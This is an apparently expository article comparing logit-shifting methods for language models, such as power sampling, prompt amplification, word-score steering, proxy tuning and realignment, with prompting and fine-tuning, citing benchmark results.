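Lowering the temperature is also a local method. Suppose a model starts with A 60 per cent of the time and then chooses between two equally likely endings. It starts with B 40 per cent of the time, and B has only one ending. A temperature of 0.25 raises each token's probability to the fourth power and rescales at each position. A global method would instead raise each whole text's probability to the fourth power and rescale once.

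| Text | Original | Temperature 0.25 | Whole text, fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first ending | 30% | 42% | 19% |
| A, second ending | 30% | 42% | 19% |
| B | 40% | 16% | 61% |

At a temperature of 0.25 applied to each token, the model picks A about 84 per cent of the time, because 0.6⁴ is about five times 0.4⁴. Applying the same temperature to whole texts gives A about 39 per cent, because its two endings contribute 2 × 0.3⁴ = 0.0162 and B contributes 0.4⁴ = 0.0256. Lowering the temperature for each token therefore makes B rarer, even though B is the most likely single text.

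Karan and Du (2025) argue in *Reasoning with Sampling* that sharpening whole texts suits reasoning. An opening can be likely because it leads to many mediocre continuations, while a less likely opening leads to one continuation that the model is confident about. Sharpening whole texts favours the second opening. This preference could be a drawback if A's two endings are just two wordings of the same correct answer, since the method would penalise the answer for having more than one wording.

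They were also testing some researchers' view that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model concentrate on solutions to which the base model already assigns high probability. If so, sampling from a sharpened base model should give similar results without training.

Their method, power sampling, can't calculate the sharpened distribution directly, so it approaches it through repeated rewriting:

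1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
2. The software picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there on.
3. The software compares the two versions and decides whether to keep the new one. It takes the ratio of their whole-text probabilities, raised to the fourth power, and corrects for how likely the model was to propose each version. If the result is at least 1, it keeps the rewrite. Otherwise the result is the probability of keeping it.
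4. After ten such attempts, the model adds the next block.

This is a form of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard technique from 1953. In the example, suppose the current text is A with its first ending and the model proposes B. The ratio is (0.4 / 0.3)⁴, or 3.16. At this temperature the model proposes the A text 2.53 times as often as B. Multiplying the two numbers gives 8, so the software always accepts B. It accepts a change from B back to the A text one time in eight. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) applies the same family of techniques to grammars.

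Karan and Du compared power sampling with training the same models on maths problems using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
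| power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on maths and did better on programming, which the reinforcement learning had not covered. But lowering the temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained on MATH500. Sharpening whole texts adds the other 5.8 points, a much smaller but still useful gain.

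Power sampling had its largest advantage over GRPO, 59.8 points, on the programming benchmark HumanEval with the model Phi-3.5-mini. It scored 73.2 per cent, compared with 58.5 for low-temperature sampling. Part of the advantage over GRPO arose because GRPO had lowered the model's score from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent.

Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. When Karan and Du drew many answers to each MATH500 problem and counted it as solved if any answer was right, power sampling overtook GRPO. Power sampling's answers were also longer than the base model's, averaging 679 tokens compared with 600, even though every extra token lowers the probability of a text.

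At that average length, this rewriting makes the model generate 8.84 times as many tokens as it would for an ordinary answer. The multiplier grows in proportion to the answer's length, so a 10,000-token answer would take about 130 times as many with the same settings.

Later methods are more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the rewriting with several drafts that the model can extend in parallel. The paper reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed, and the method matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on positions where the model is uncertain, to avoid near-duplicates.

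Results on harder problems are less encouraging. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested power sampling with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME competition problems. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling got 13.8 per cent right, compared with 9.6 for sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and 13.3 for greedy decoding, which takes far less compute. On 90 problems from earlier years, it got 10.0 per cent, the same as ordinary sampling and slightly below greedy decoding's 11.1.

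Power sampling also raised the share of AIME replies with no final answer from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent. This is probably because a looping text can have a high overall probability, since its repetitions are very probable. Sharpening whole texts helps only to the extent that the model's most probable texts are also its best.

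## How does shifting logits compare with prompting?

People usually get different text from a model by asking for it in the prompt. An instruction also changes the logits, but the user chooses only its words. How much each token's logit changes depends on how the model processes those words, so if the effect is too weak, the user can only rephrase the instruction and try again.

### Turning an instruction up or down

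Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, set the strength of an instruction directly. At each position, their software runs the model on the same text with and without the instruction, then subtracts one set of logits from the other. The difference is the shift that the instruction causes. Ordinary prompting adds this difference once, but software can add any multiple of it:

steered logits = logits without + s × (logits with − logits without)

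Here s is the strength. At s = 0 the instruction has no effect, and s = 1 is ordinary prompting. Values above 1 exaggerate the instruction, and negative values push the model away from it. This method is contrastive steering with two prompts. Some researchers set 0 at ordinary prompting, which is s = 1 here. All strengths below use the formula's scale.

Suppose the instruction is "mention the seasoning" and the possible words after "The soup was" are "hot", "cold", "salty" and "paprika". The instruction raises the logit of "salty" from 0 to 1 and that of "paprika" from −4 to −2. It leaves "hot" at 2 and "cold" at 1.

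| Next word | s = −1 | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 71% | 66% | 57% | 40% | 20% | 1% |
| cold | 26% | 24% | 21% | 15% | 7% | 0.5% |
| salty | 4% | 9% | 21% | 40% | 53% | 26% |
| paprika | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 20% | 72% |

Doubling the strength makes "salty" as likely as "hot", which may be what the user wanted. At s = 5, the model usually writes "The soup was paprika". "Paprika" is related to seasoning but doesn't fit the sentence, so its logit starts very low. But its logit rises by 2 for each unit of strength, while the logit for "salty" rises by only 1, so "paprika" eventually overtakes "salty".

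Real models break down in much the same way. Pei and colleagues found that text tended to degenerate at strengths beyond 2.5 in either direction, because nonsensical tokens gained too much probability. They suggest truncating the distribution before applying the shift. In the example, dropping every word below 1 per cent at s = 0 would remove "paprika" and keep "salty".

### Results with two prompts

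Pei and colleagues mainly used OPT-6.7B, a base model. In one test, it continued 1,000 highly toxic openings. Adding a sentence saying that the text was not toxic raised the average toxicity score from 0.375 to 0.441, perhaps because mentioning profanity to a base model makes profanity more likely. The researchers used this effect by writing a sentence that announced toxic text and applying it at s = −1, which lowered the score to 0.299. Human raters judged 44 per cent of these continuations toxic, compared with 56 per cent for the unmodified model, but the share they called fluent fell from 62 to 57 per cent.

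Amplification also helped with a positive instruction. When the model had to continue a favourable film review in a negative tone, it succeeded 17 per cent of the time with no instruction, 31 per cent with ordinary prompting and 63 per cent at s = 2. However, the text became less fluent, with perplexity rising from 53.5 with ordinary prompting to 68.4 at s = 2.

*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) takes the same formula from image generation. Earlier image generators used a separate classifier to push a picture towards its label. Classifier-free guidance instead pushes the picture by comparing the model's own predictions with and without the label.

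At s = 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 73.6 to 81.3 per cent. But all four LLaMA models lost accuracy on three of the nine tests, including a trivia test on which LLaMA-7B fell from 56.0 to 52.7 per cent. On the HumanEval programming problems, a small code model improved from 11.0 to 11.8 per cent at s = 1.1 but fell to 8.6 per cent at s = 2. With 100 attempts at each problem, the share it solved fell from 22.0 to 20.1 per cent even at s = 1.1. Guidance concentrates probability on fewer tokens, so it tends to reduce variety.

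Their most relevant test for everyday use involved GPT4All-J, an early open chat model. The researchers changed about a word in its system prompt, for example to ask for a "sad" response, and subtracted the logits under the default system prompt, which amplifies only the sadness. At strength s = 3, people judged that the amplified reply followed the system prompt better 75 per cent of the time. They were evenly split on which reply answered the user's question better, but the amplified replies did worse on this at s = 4 and above. The study collected 611 votes across six strengths, so each figure is probably based on only about a hundred votes.

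*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) amplified facts about the user instead of instructions. In one example, Llama 2 7B Chat explained Newton's second law to someone who had said "I am a toddler". At strength s = 0 it gave the textbook definition, and at higher strengths its replies included giggling and talk of toys. In a study of film descriptions, 15 people each rated how well 70 replies suited a stated taste. Ratings rose with strength between s = 0 and s = 4 (correlation 0.67).

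Making a reply more personal doesn't always improve it. For a user who enjoyed comedies, the model's replies at low strengths acknowledged that *Blade Runner 2049* wasn't one. At s = 4, the reply focused on jokes and praised an actor's "campy" delivery. Amplification can also bring out stereotypes. At low strengths, the model explained Newton's law similarly to a white and a black science enthusiast, but at s = 4 its example for the black user involved a police officer trying to stop them.

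The same method can weaken a prompt, which is hard to do with words. When the model paraphrased tweets in the style of someone's earlier ones, its output matched the person's real tweets best at s = 0.5. The overlap score was 0.42, compared with 0.40 without the earlier tweets and 0.39 with ordinary prompting. The differences are small. He and colleagues plausibly suggest that weakening the prompt helped because the old tweets contained a lot of irrelevant material. Negative strengths, which push the model away from a prompt, are less useful. Pushing away from "I am weak in STEM" did not make the model treat the user as an expert, perhaps because being weak in STEM has many opposites, including being good at art.

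### When the request conflicts with training

The best comparison with prompting in post-trained models is *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a January paper on what it calls system prompt strength. Dong and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They subtracted the logits under a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" from those under the wanted prompt. Here are some of the results, in per cent:

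| Model and measure | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: rules on format and length followed | 71.8 | 80.3 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: off-topic questions refused | 17.9 | 60.6 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: on-topic questions accepted | 98.9 | 72.5 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B: maths correct when playing a weak student | 91.0 | 31.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B: maths correct when playing a strong student | 92.5 | 90.0 | 75.5 |

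The difference is most striking for the weak student. Under an ordinary prompt, the model agreed to play a struggling pupil but then solved nearly every problem, because its training as a capable assistant overrode the request. Amplification reversed this, and the model made more mistakes. But at s = 3 the strong student also got worse, so some of the extra mistakes probably come from general damage to the model rather than better acting.

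On rules about format and length, all five models improved by 1.1 to 8.5 points at s = 2. At s = 3, four of the five did worse than with ordinary prompting. Dong and colleagues conclude that a request needs more strength the more it conflicts with the assistant's habits.

In the refusal tests, the effect depended on which prompt Dong and colleagues subtracted. The wanted prompt told the model to answer questions in one field, such as medicine, and refuse all others. Subtracting the default prompt made Llama 3.1 8B refuse more questions of every kind, and at s = 3 it refused most of the questions it was supposed to answer. When they instead subtracted a prompt describing an overly helpful assistant that answers every question, the model still accepted 97.1 per cent of on-topic questions at s = 3 and refused 55.3 per cent of off-topic ones. However, it refused only 3.5 per cent of off-topic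 questions written to trick it, compared with 30.4 per cent when they subtracted the default prompt.

*SDA* (Xia and Deng, 2026) adjusts the strength of amplification for each question. GPT-4.1 rates the model's ordinary reply out of 100, and the lower the rating, the more the method amplifies an instruction to be helpful, harmless or honest. A rating of 100 adds nothing to ordinary prompting, and a rating of 50 adds 0.46 times a constant that the user sets. Across eight open-weight models, the steered model's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 64 percentage points on helpfulness, 30 on honesty and 11.5 on harmlessness. These figures are weak evidence about amplification itself, because much of the gain may come from ordinary prompting. Xia and Deng describe the unsteered model as having no alignment applied, which suggests that it never saw the instruction. GPT-4.1 also judged the final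 replies, after its ratings had set the strength.

### Steering by word counts

A user can also steer without describing the goal in words at all, by supplying examples of the wanted style. This is the approach of SWAI, the method by An and colleagues that boosts likely tokens typical of a class of texts. For each token, they calculate:

score = (log-odds in the wanted class − log-odds in the other classes) / standard error

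The standard error is roughly the square root of 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the token's counts in the wanted class and in the others. Suppose a word appears 300 times in 100,000 tokens of elementary texts and 200 times in 200,000 tokens of harder ones. Its odds are three times as high in the elementary texts, a difference of 1.1 in log-odds. Dividing this by the standard error of 0.09 gives a score of 12. If the word appeared only 3 times in the elementary texts and 2 times in the harder ones, with the same difference in log-odds, the standard error would be 0.91 and the score 1.2. Adding a small count keeps the formula usable when a word is missing from one class.

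In the real data, the top elementary tokens were "people", the full stop and "very". The advanced list included "being", "which" and the comma. Raising the full stop's logit should shorten sentences, so logit shifts based on word counts can affect sentence structure as well as vocabulary.

At each position, the software takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. An and colleagues tested this on base Llama models, with GPT-4o judging whether each text had the wanted property. The figures are percentages of texts that did:

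| Task | Prompting | Word scores |
|---|---|---|
| reading level, three classes (8B model) | 37.1 | 84.5 |
| reading level, three classes (1B model) | 28.9 | 71.1 |
| politeness, three classes (8B model) | 56.7 | 77.2 |
| politeness, three classes (1B model) | 49.5 | 79.2 |
| toxicity, two classes | 50.3 | 78.3 |

The toxicity test also counted failures to write toxic text when the task called for it. Prompting produced toxic text in 0.5 per cent of those cases, and word scores produced it in 38.5 per cent.

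Accuracy clearly depends on which score each token gets. Shuffling the scores among the tokens lowered accuracy on reading level by 28 to 46 points. Using the advanced scores to write elementary texts lowered it from 91.7 to 9.5 per cent.

With Gemini 3.5 Flash as a second AI judge, reading-level accuracy was 85.2 per cent. Three human judges recognised the intended level less often, in 78 per cent of elementary texts, 63 per cent of intermediate texts and 73 per cent of advanced texts. They rated only steered texts, so their ratings can't show how steering compares with prompting.

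The scores also don't measure whether a text makes sense or keeps the meaning of the original. Adding 1.5 to the full stop's logit can make prose simpler, but it doesn't correct errors in the content. One sample, an elementary text about the Amazon, says that rainforests exist outside Africa and then gives "other parts of Africa" as the example.

### What each method does better

Amplification gives finer control over strength than wording does, and it can give two parts of a prompt different strengths. He and colleagues asked for a place to visit in Tokyo and separately amplified "I am hungry" and "I am feeling adventurous". The recommendations shifted with the settings, though at equal strengths one fact could overwhelm the other. The same strength can help in one case and hurt in another, so the user has to tune it for each task. A strength of 3, for example, was best for GPT4All-J's system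 prompts but harmful for most models' formatting.

Amplification may also make results depend less on how a prompt is worded. Dong and colleagues tested five wordings of the same formatting rules on Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy ranged from 56.8 to 63.8 per cent with ordinary prompting and from 65.0 to 68.6 per cent with amplification at s = 2. The wording that worked best under ordinary prompting worked worst when amplified, so a user who plans to amplify a prompt should test it with amplification.

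Prompting is usually safer for fluency, because the model still samples from its own distribution. The evidence on logit shifts is mixed. Word scores lowered the 8B model's perplexity from 12.0 to 8.9 on reading level but raised it from 18.6 to 25.9 on politeness.

Prompting also takes less computation than amplification, which roughly doubles it by running the model a second time. Sanchez and colleagues tested whether using a model twice as large would be a better use of that extra computation. They found no significant difference on five of nine tests, and each option did better on two of the other four. A smaller model with amplification needs less memory, which could be the deciding factor for someone with a single graphics card. Word scores add almost no computation to a run, but somebody has to collect and label the texts first.

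Prompts express complicated requests far better than lists of words do. A prompt can ask for a story in which the narrator slowly realises that her brother is lying, which no list of typical words can express. Amplification starts from a prompt, so it can strengthen such a request, but only as the model interprets it. If the model treats the brother as the narrator, a higher strength will move the story further from what was asked.

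Prompting also works without access to the logits or log-probabilities, which the other methods need at every step.

### Were the prompts good enough?

The largest gains over prompting come from models that were bad at following prompts. An and colleagues told a base model that it was a writing assistant and should paraphrase an article at an elementary level, and it did barely better than chance. A stronger baseline would have shown the model a few elementary-level articles first, or used a post-trained model. Pei and colleagues' failed request to avoid toxicity is a weak baseline for the same reason.

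*Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (2024) made the fairer comparison by testing models trained to follow instructions, and it got the opposite result. Prompting beat the specialised control methods at both meeting the constraint and fluency in every task setting. For toxicity, sentiment and topic, the best methods were competitive with human writers. Structural constraints were still hard to meet, and a request for exactly two verbs could fail every time. The study predates SWAI and system prompt strength, but it is a good reason to discount comparisons based only on base models.

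This objection applies less to the results from Dong and colleagues, because they started from a working prompt on post-trained models and still improved on it. Their results also support An and colleagues' choice of reading level as a test. With ordinary prompting, all five models missed the target when asked to write like someone of a given age, by an average of 1.7 to 3.4 school grades, and amplification reduced the error in every case.

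None of these studies tested a model with more than 70 billion parameters or any of today's leading models, and size alone doesn't predict how such models would behave. Qwen2.5 got worse at playing the weak student as its size increased, solving 88 per cent of the problems with 7 billion parameters and 94.5 per cent with 32 billion. But Olmo 3.1, also with 32 billion, solved only 19 per cent under the same ordinary prompt, which left little for amplification to fix. Post-training probably explains the difference. Amplification would help less with a current model that already plays a weak student convincingly, and it would still double the computation needed to run the model.

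That may help explain why few people use the method. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that classifier-free guidance is still not widely adopted for running language models. For people with access to the logits, Dong and colleagues recommend writing a clear prompt first, then trying strengths between 1.5 and 2, and going higher only if the model still doesn't comply.

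## How does shifting logits compare with fine-tuning?

Unlike shifting logits, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. But the ideal result of one common kind of fine-tuning is exactly a shift in the model's log-probabilities.

In that kind of training, each reply earns a reward, r, often from a second model that predicts how people would rate it. A model trained on reward alone tends to drift towards odd replies that the rating model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

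objective = average reward − β × KL divergence from the original model

A large β keeps the model close to where it started. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, build on a known result about which distribution over replies maximises this objective:

new probability = original probability × exp(r / β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives a constant, β ln Z, minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the formula's distribution. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when the model matches the formula.

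Suppose every reply is one of the four words that could follow "The soup was", the reward is 1 for "salty" and 0 for the others, and β is 0.5. Then r / β is 2 for "salty", so perfect training would add exactly 2 to its logit and raise its probability from 9 to 41 per cent, as in the first example. The objective would then be 0.22, compared with 0.09 for the original model and −0.22 for a model that always writes "salty".

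The formula also works backwards:

r = β × ln(new probability / original probability) + constant

The constant is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so comparing a model before and after training recovers the reward, apart from that constant. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this applies to any fine-tuned model, even one trained only on example replies, because each is the optimum for some reward. Software can then add the difference between the two versions to the logits of another model.

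### From whole replies to single tokens

The formula gives the probability of a whole reply, but software picks one token at a time. The exact shift for a token is the logarithm of the average of exp(r / β) over everything the original model might write after it. If r is zero for texts in the right format and minus infinity for all others, this average is the probability that the original model will finish with a valid text after choosing that token. A format mask leaves this factor out.

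Reward-guided decoding uses a trained scorer to raise or lower the probabilities of candidate tokens. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2024), Mudgal and colleagues train the scorer to predict, from an unfinished reply, the reward that the finished one will earn. An ordinary reward model is poorly suited to this because it has only learned to judge finished replies and must score each candidate token separately. Later "autoregressive" reward models score the whole vocabulary in one pass, as a language model does.

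A fine-tuned model and its original can together score a token by the difference between their log-probabilities. If training reached its optimum, this difference is the exact logit shift for the reward, including the forecast of what comes next. But that forecast assumes the original model writes the continuation. A different model would continue differently, so adding the difference to its logits only approximates training it on the same reward.

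### Borrowing a small model's training

Researchers combined models this way before they worked out the link to rewards. GeDi and DExperts, both from 2021, used small helper models to control properties such as toxicity. GeDi uses a small model that can generate text in either of two classes, and favours tokens to which this model assigns a higher probability in the wanted class than in the other. DExperts adds the logits of an expert model and subtracts those of an anti-expert.

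An and colleagues compared DExperts and GeDi with prompting on base Llama models, with uneven results. On politeness with the 8-billion-parameter model, DExperts was right 69 per cent of the time, prompting 57 per cent and GeDi 22 per cent. On reading level, DExperts scored 35 per cent and GeDi 39 per cent, while guessing would get a third right.

Contrastive decoding, from Li and colleagues, compares two untuned models of different sizes. It subtracts a fraction of the small model's log-probabilities from the large model's, which favours what only the large model has learned.

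Proxy tuning applies the DExperts formula to fine-tuning in general. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, fine-tune a small model, or download one that somebody else has fine-tuned, and transfer the change to a large base model:

steered logits = large base + (small tuned − small base)

Mitchell and colleagues use the same formula under the name emulated fine-tuning. One of their examples is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Here it is with made-up logits and only three possible next words:

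| Next word | Large base | Small tuned | Small base | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 93.6% |
| Boston | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 1955 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 1.7% |

The large base model gives Paris, the right city, a much higher probability than Boston, but it gives 72 per cent to the year because it hasn't learned to answer the question that was asked. The small tuned model answers with a place, but it gives 73 per cent to Boston. Subtracting the small base model's logits from the small tuned model's gives −4 for the year and +1 for each city. Adding these differences to the large model's logits makes the year unlikely and keeps Paris as far ahead of Boston as before.

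### How much carries over?

Liu and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 models. They steered the base model with 70 billion parameters (70B) using the difference between the 7B chat and base models, then compared the result with the real 70B chat model. These are percentages, and lower is better only in the last row:

| Test | 70B base | 7B chat | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
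| open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K maths | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| misleading questions, written answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| toxic replies to hateful text | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy tuning closed 88 per cent of the gap between the base and chat models on average, and 91 per cent for the 13B model. That measure is generous because the base model can hardly follow instructions. By the same measure, the 7B chat model alone closes about 76 per cent of the gap between the 70B base and chat models. On maths, proxy tuning the 70B model gained only 9.0 of the 28.8 points that separate the 7B and 70B chat models.

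On misleading questions, the proxy-tuned 70B model gave true answers 92 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the real chat model, and was only slightly less informative. Fine-tuning the weights directly may have damaged some of what the base model had learned.

Proxy tuning worked well for narrow tasks. With a 7B model fine-tuned on trivia questions, the steered 70B model scored 62.7 per cent, close to the 63.1 per cent of a 70B model fine-tuned directly. With a 7B model fine-tuned on GSM8K, it scored 53.9 per cent, compared with 67.9 for direct fine-tuning and 40.6 for the small model alone. More than 99.7 per cent of the time, the steered models also followed the unusual format of the training answers, which put the final number after four hash signs. A shift taken from a small model can therefore make even a very unlikely token the most likely one.

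Steering worked less well for programming. On one benchmark, the steered 70B model solved 50.6 per cent of problems within ten attempts, while the small code model used to steer it solved 53.6 per cent by itself. A larger base model's general training evidently adds little once the small model has been trained extensively in the relevant field.

Mitchell and colleagues used a stricter measure, with the small tuned model as the baseline instead of the large base model. They tested three families of models on everyday requests and on questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Steering a large base model with a small model's fine-tuning captured nearly 70 per cent of the large tuned model's improvement in factual accuracy. Steering a small base model with a large model's fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness. These results fit the common view that knowledge comes mainly from the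 first stage of training.

GPT-4 judged both qualities. On 100 replies, it agreed with human annotators only 61 per cent of the time about whether a reply contained a factual error. When the researchers examined 30 of the disagreements closely, GPT-4 was right in 77 per cent of them. It may therefore be a better judge than hurried human annotators, but the measurements are still noisy.

### Adjusting training after it has finished

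Developers usually have to guess a good value for β, train a model, and start again if the model changes too little or becomes too strange. The formula offers a shortcut, since doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that models trained to the optimum with different values of β differ only in how strongly they apply the same log-ratio. One trained model can therefore approximate all the others.

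The software uses the same formula as for amplifying a prompt, but with the trained and original models in place of the two prompts. A strength s of 1 gives the trained model, and a strength of 2 approximates a model trained with half the β. In one example, a user asks how to make a fake credit card. At s = 0 the model gives instructions. At s = 1/6 it says it doesn't condone crime but offers a general overview, and at s = 1 it strongly advises against it. At s = 10 it still refuses, but the words start to run together.

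The method doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest using it to find a promising strength, then training a model with the matching β. They report that realigned and retrained models behave very similarly.

Mitchell and colleagues trained one small model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then added the resulting logit changes to a base model's logits in varying proportions. This let them trade helpfulness against harmlessness without further training, and the trade-offs were better with a 70B base model than with a 7B one.

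### How many tokens does post-training change?

A borrowed shift is more likely to work if fine-tuning changes little. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how much it changes by having a chat model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token. At every position in each answer, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the token the chat model chose.

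For Llama 2 7B, the base and chat models agreed on the top token at 77.7 per cent of positions, and the chat model's choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2 per cent. Lin and colleagues called positions where it fell outside the top three "shifted". Shifted positions made up only 5 to 7 per cent of tokens in each of the three pairs of models they tested.

The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or began warnings and refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". In a reply about the smallest breed of dog, the base model's predictions already matched the word "Chihuahua" and the figures for its size. The differences were largest at the start of a reply and shrank as it went on. Lin and colleagues took this as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that post-training mainly teaches a model which style to answer in.

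They also tried to get the same style without training, using a prompt with three carefully written examples and some general instructions. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their post-trained versions in an evaluation that covered helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy and safety.

But the comparison understates how differently the two models behave when they write alone, because in it the base model always continues text that the chat model wrote. At a rate of 6 per cent, a 200-token reply contains about 12 shifted tokens. The base model would probably have written something else at each of them, and a single "sorry" can determine whether the whole reply is a refusal.

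In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) built a method on this finding. They found that base models tend to give their top token a low probability at the positions where post-training matters. Positions where that probability was below 50 per cent made up only 11 per cent of all positions but included more than 80 per cent of the shifted ones.

In this method, the large base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold. A small post-trained model then supplies the next word, and the base model continues. In one maths problem, 43 children try out for a basketball team, 26 are called back, and the model must work out how many didn't make the cut. Llama 2 70B on its own immediately answered 21. After the small model inserted "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", the large model worked through the problem and reached the right answer, 17.

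These are average scores on 11 benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model family | Large base | Small tuned | Nudging | Large tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

On a smaller sample, nudging beat proxy tuning by 5 to 10 points in each family, even though it replaces only about a tenth of the tokens. Some of its lead over the large tuned models comes from avoiding their recurring mistakes. For example, in a puzzle about the final state of a coin, these models tended to answer that there was a 50 per cent chance of either side, which nudging mostly avoided. The matching averages show that a small model can provide most of the help a large base model needs to answer questions like these, but they don't show that nudging reproduces the effects of fine-tuning.

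### Is training for reasoning just as shallow?

The models in those studies were trained to be pleasant assistants. Reasoning models are trained on problems with checkable answers, which can raise their accuracy several times over. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two reasoning models made from it by reinforcement learning. The next-token distribution barely changed at more than 98 per cent of positions for one of them, SimpleRL, and at more than 83 per cent for the stronger one, which was trained with a method called DAPO.

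The researchers then let the base model write and swapped in tokens from the trained model only where the two distributions differed by more than a set amount. They also tried the reverse, swapping base-model tokens into the trained model's reasoning. These are the results on AIME 2024, with replies limited to 8,000 tokens:

| Experiment | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
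| SimpleRL tokens in base text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| DAPO tokens in base text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| base tokens in SimpleRL text | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| base tokens in DAPO text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

A few dozen tokens can therefore account for the whole effect of training. Where the two models differed substantially, the trained model's top choice was usually already among the base model's top three, more than 80 per cent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 per cent for SimpleRL. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader but led to different reasoning. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so no single swap explained the difference.

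This training is not superficial, though. The experiment shows that the changes are concentrated in a few places, but the base model reached the higher accuracy only because a trained model chose both where to step in and what to write. Those choices could supply far more information than the answer itself contains. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes about 10 bits to specify, while the 280 swaps could contribute 280 bits to the working if each supplied just one.

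Not all fine-tuning concentrates its changes in a few positions, either. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on worked examples instead, its distributions changed at far more positions throughout the reply. Lin and colleagues had found few shifted tokens in models trained on examples, but they counted only changes in rank, and their models were learning to chat rather than to reason.

The direction in which training changes a token's probability helps to locate the important tokens. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026) replaced a base model's token whenever training had made that token much less likely. Replacing about 10 per cent of tokens this way was enough to match the trained model's accuracy. They had to replace more tokens when they chose positions by entropy or by the size of the overall change.

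They also pushed a DAPO-trained 32B model slightly further in the direction its training had taken it, at a strength of 1.1 on the scale where 1 is the trained model. Doing this at about 5 per cent of positions raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 52.5 to 55.3 per cent, and doing it at 20 per cent of positions raised it to 55.1. The gain is less than one problem out of 30, and running the base model alongside the trained one is a lot of extra computation for that.

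### What a shift can express

In principle, logit shifts can reproduce any fine-tuned model exactly. At each position, the software would add the difference between the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities and the original's. But calculating these shifts requires the fine-tuned model, so practical methods use more limited shifts that don't require it. The most limited is a fixed logit bias, which applies the same shift at every position.

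*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) studies pre-logit steering, a method between these extremes. A model's last step is to multiply its final activations by a fixed table of weights to get the logits. Pre-logit steering adds a vector to those activations just before this step.

The vector can't set every logit independently, because a model has far fewer final activations than tokens in its vocabulary. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 final activations and about 128,000 tokens. If a model had a single activation, with a weight of 1 for "hot", 0 for "cold" and −1 for "loud", adding 2 to the activation would raise the logit of "hot" by 2 and lower the logit of "loud" by 2. No change to the activation could raise "cold" relative to both other words.

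A second limit is that the method uses one vector for each position in the reply, so the 50th token gets the same vector whatever the first 49 were. The ideal distribution, given by exp(r / β), usually needs shifts that depend on the text so far. Entesari and colleagues therefore treat it as generally unattainable and look for a good distribution among those the vectors can produce.

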